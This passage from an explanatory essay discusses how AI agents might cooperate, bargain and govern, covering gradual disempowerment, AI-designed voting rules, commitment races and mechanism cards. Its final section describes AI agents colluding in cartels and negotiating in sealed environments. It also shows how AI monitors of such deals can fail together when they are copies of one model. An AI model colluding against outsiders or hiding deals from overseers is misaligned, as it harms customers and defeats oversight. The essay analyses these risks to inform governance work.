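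If this is right, the long record of contracts, companies and elections is weaker evidence than it seems that these institutions will work for AI systems. People have always been on both sides of them, and that may explain some of the success credited to their rules. An election in which AI delegates vote and an AI administration carries out the result could follow every rule and still lack the pressure that makes governments respond to the public.

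One critical paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment could cause strikes, political upheaval and a collapse in consumer spending. Any of these could delay the chip factories and data centres that AI progress depends on.

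The oil comparison is also imperfect, because Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But the example suggests that institutions have to be strong before the money arrives, which is a reason to act early.

As with the production web, one can ask why voters with honest AI advisers would let this happen. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each system affects the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Governments that hold back fall behind their rivals. The loss of influence seems much better supported than the last step in the argument, from lost influence to possible extinction. That step requires that nobody who still has power cares enough about everyone else to keep them alive.

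Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much of it AI systems accumulate, strengthening human control, and studying how to align whole societies as well as individual systems.

### Who should design new institutions?

One view in the original forum discussion was that researchers should align an AI with a single principal and let it solve the remaining problems. A participant in the later debate with Critch similarly argued that aligned systems could do the technical research on cooperation once they were smart enough, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI.

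Experiments give this view some support. In Democratic AI, a project DeepMind researchers published in 2022, people played an online investment game for money. They started with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a common fund. An AI designed a rule for sharing out the fund, and a majority of players voted for it over rules that people had designed. The AI's rule reduced the initial inequality and penalised free-riders. Human judges also preferred the Habermas Machine's group statements to those of human mediators.

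In both cases, though, people chose the goal, and the researchers could repeat the task many times with little at stake, whereas a country can't try out hundreds of constitutions. Approval is also an imperfect test of whether a rule is good. In *CoopEval*, the contracts that the models approved for the public goods game left Claude worse off than if nobody had contributed.

The forum reply argued for starting earlier. It predicted that AI systems would eventually do most of the work of improving cooperation, but said people could get the benefits much sooner by doing some of it themselves. This would matter most if AI caused chaos before it became much better than people at designing institutions. In July 2026, the agents built a working message board within days, which shows how quickly new arrangements can appear before anyone has agreed on rules for them.

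Some early mistakes may also be permanent. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of whatever they are dividing before seeing that the other has done the same. The demands total 120%, and a better institution can't help afterwards if neither system can back down. The agenda therefore recommends advancing research on cooperative commitments ahead of research on other kinds of commitments. Cooperative commitments include the safe Pareto improvements that could stop the two delivery robots from colliding.

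Christiano's reasons for doing alignment research early apply here too. He argued that a few people can make a large difference while a field is small, that fields are hard to expand quickly, and that fast AI progress may leave no time to start from nothing.

The case for early human work is weaker where decisions are easy to reverse. For example, a town loses little by waiting a few years for an AI to design a better auction for parking permits. It makes sense for people to start with whatever is hardest to undo, such as binding commitments between powerful systems or the registers that record who is responsible for an agent.

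The asker added that if people asked an aligned system how to solve a multi-multi problem, they might not understand its answer, and that they would be better able to judge it if they had done the research themselves. The asker thought this probably applied only to prosaic cooperation.

The rule from the Democratic AI project is mild evidence against the worry, because it was easy to summarise. It rewarded players for sharing a large part of what they had, so sharing 2 out of 2 counted for more than sharing 2 out of 10. Nonprosaic mechanisms can be far less intuitive. For example, FairBot's mirror image sounds more generous than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other. Someone choosing between them by description could easily pick the wrong one.

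People can use a design safely without following every step of it. A computer can check a long proof that no person could have found. But a proof covers only the property someone wrote down, and people have to understand that property well enough to know whether they want it. For example, a proof that no member could gain by leaving an agreement would be just as valid for a price-fixing cartel.

### Tools, cards and bargaining products

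Some proposals use today's AI to help people coordinate, without waiting for a superintelligence. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to coordinate, find deals that benefit everyone, work through disagreements and hold each other to account. A reader commented that once people trust an AI intermediary, they may attempt kinds of deals that nobody tries today. The reader also asked who would control the intermediary, since its owner could gain the kind of power a payment network's owner has.

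Other work aims to help designers choose between mechanisms. AI companies often publish a "model card" that summarises what a model is for, how they tested it and where its limits lie. Tewolde proposes a similar *mechanism card* for ways of supporting cooperation. The *CoopEval* results would already fill much of a card for contracting:

| Part of the card | Possible entry for contracting |
|---|---|
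| Infrastructure it needs | A way to propose contracts, vote on them and enforce payments |
| Theoretical guarantee | If everyone strictly prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, contracts can sustain it |
| Version tested | Six language models in four social dilemmas, with free and automatic enforcement |
| Performance | 0.80, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation |
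| Observed problems | One model did worse in the public goods game than if nobody had contributed |

Such a card would show the designer of a flour market that the good score depends on free enforcement, which the market may not have. Tewolde expects no mechanism to be best everywhere, because designers control different things in different settings. A card is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a company selling a contract platform would have little reason to test the platform against skilled cheats. Tewolde's group is now studying how mechanisms perform against deceptive opponents, and whether stronger agents can use them to exploit weaker ones.

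Such tools are hard to build for a future that nobody can see clearly. In November 2022, for example, Dougherty proposed bargaining protocols for a world in which 5 to 50 institutions compete and trade while AI advances rapidly. The protocols were to be easy and pleasant for programmers to use, with guarantees from *formal verification*, or mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Dougherty thought that one system might still come to dominate, but that people's ability to bargain and trade beforehand would greatly influence the outcome.

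The plan was meant for the years from about 2028 until AI transformed the economy. It assumed a period of narrow AI services, each doing a limited job, followed by a period of agents running out of control. One reader thought transformative AI would arrive sooner than the plan assumed. Dougherty later judged the forecast about narrow services badly wrong, citing OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that many Moltbook users run.

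This mistake affects the schedule more than the idea. General-purpose agents need ways to bargain at least as much as narrow services do, and they need them sooner. Proving how a neural-network agent will behave is very hard, but engineers can still prove properties of the protocol it uses. For example, they could prove that an escrow program pays the mill only after the bakery has confirmed delivery.

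### Preventing collusion

When the two mills keep the price of flour at 400 a tonne instead of letting competition push it down to their cost of 300, they gain 10,000 a month between them and their customers lose 10,000. An evaluation that counted only the mills' payoffs would rate this as excellent cooperation, and one that added up everyone's gains and losses would total zero and show no harm. Tewolde therefore argues that evaluations have to account for who benefits and who bears the costs.

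This distinction isn't built into the tools. The easy negotiation that lets 120 households make a joint offer also lets 120 companies organise a cartel that would once have been too large to manage. Existing law provides a partial safeguard. Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts, so cartel members have to trust one another, and many cartels break down when someone cheats. Agents that can verify each other's programs may not need a court to enforce their agreements, so nonprosaic cooperation could remove one of the obstacles that now protect customers.

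A ban on all agreements between competitors would be too broad. If the boards in Critch's story agreed to slow down and check on their AI chief executives, they would be competitors agreeing to compete less, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one reason they might fail to reach such a deal. Regulators could instead review these agreements in advance and approve those that protect outsiders. They would need to read the terms, which is difficult if agents negotiate millions of deals or negotiate in sealed environments.

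Regulators could use AI monitors to read the deals. But Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that similar systems can fail together, and that their shared failure can look exactly like genuine agreement. Suppose a regulator has three monitors check each deal, and each misses 10% of illegal ones. All three will miss only 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they are copies of one model and make identical errors. The regulator then sees three confident approvals for each illegal deal they miss. Buying the monitors from different companies should help, though perhaps less than regulators would hope. On Habermolt, opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere were about as similar to one another as opinions from the site's own agents were.

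Independence also depends on who pays for the monitors. A platform that both hosted the mills' negotiations and ran the monitors would have little reason to report a cartel that paid it a fee on every tonne.
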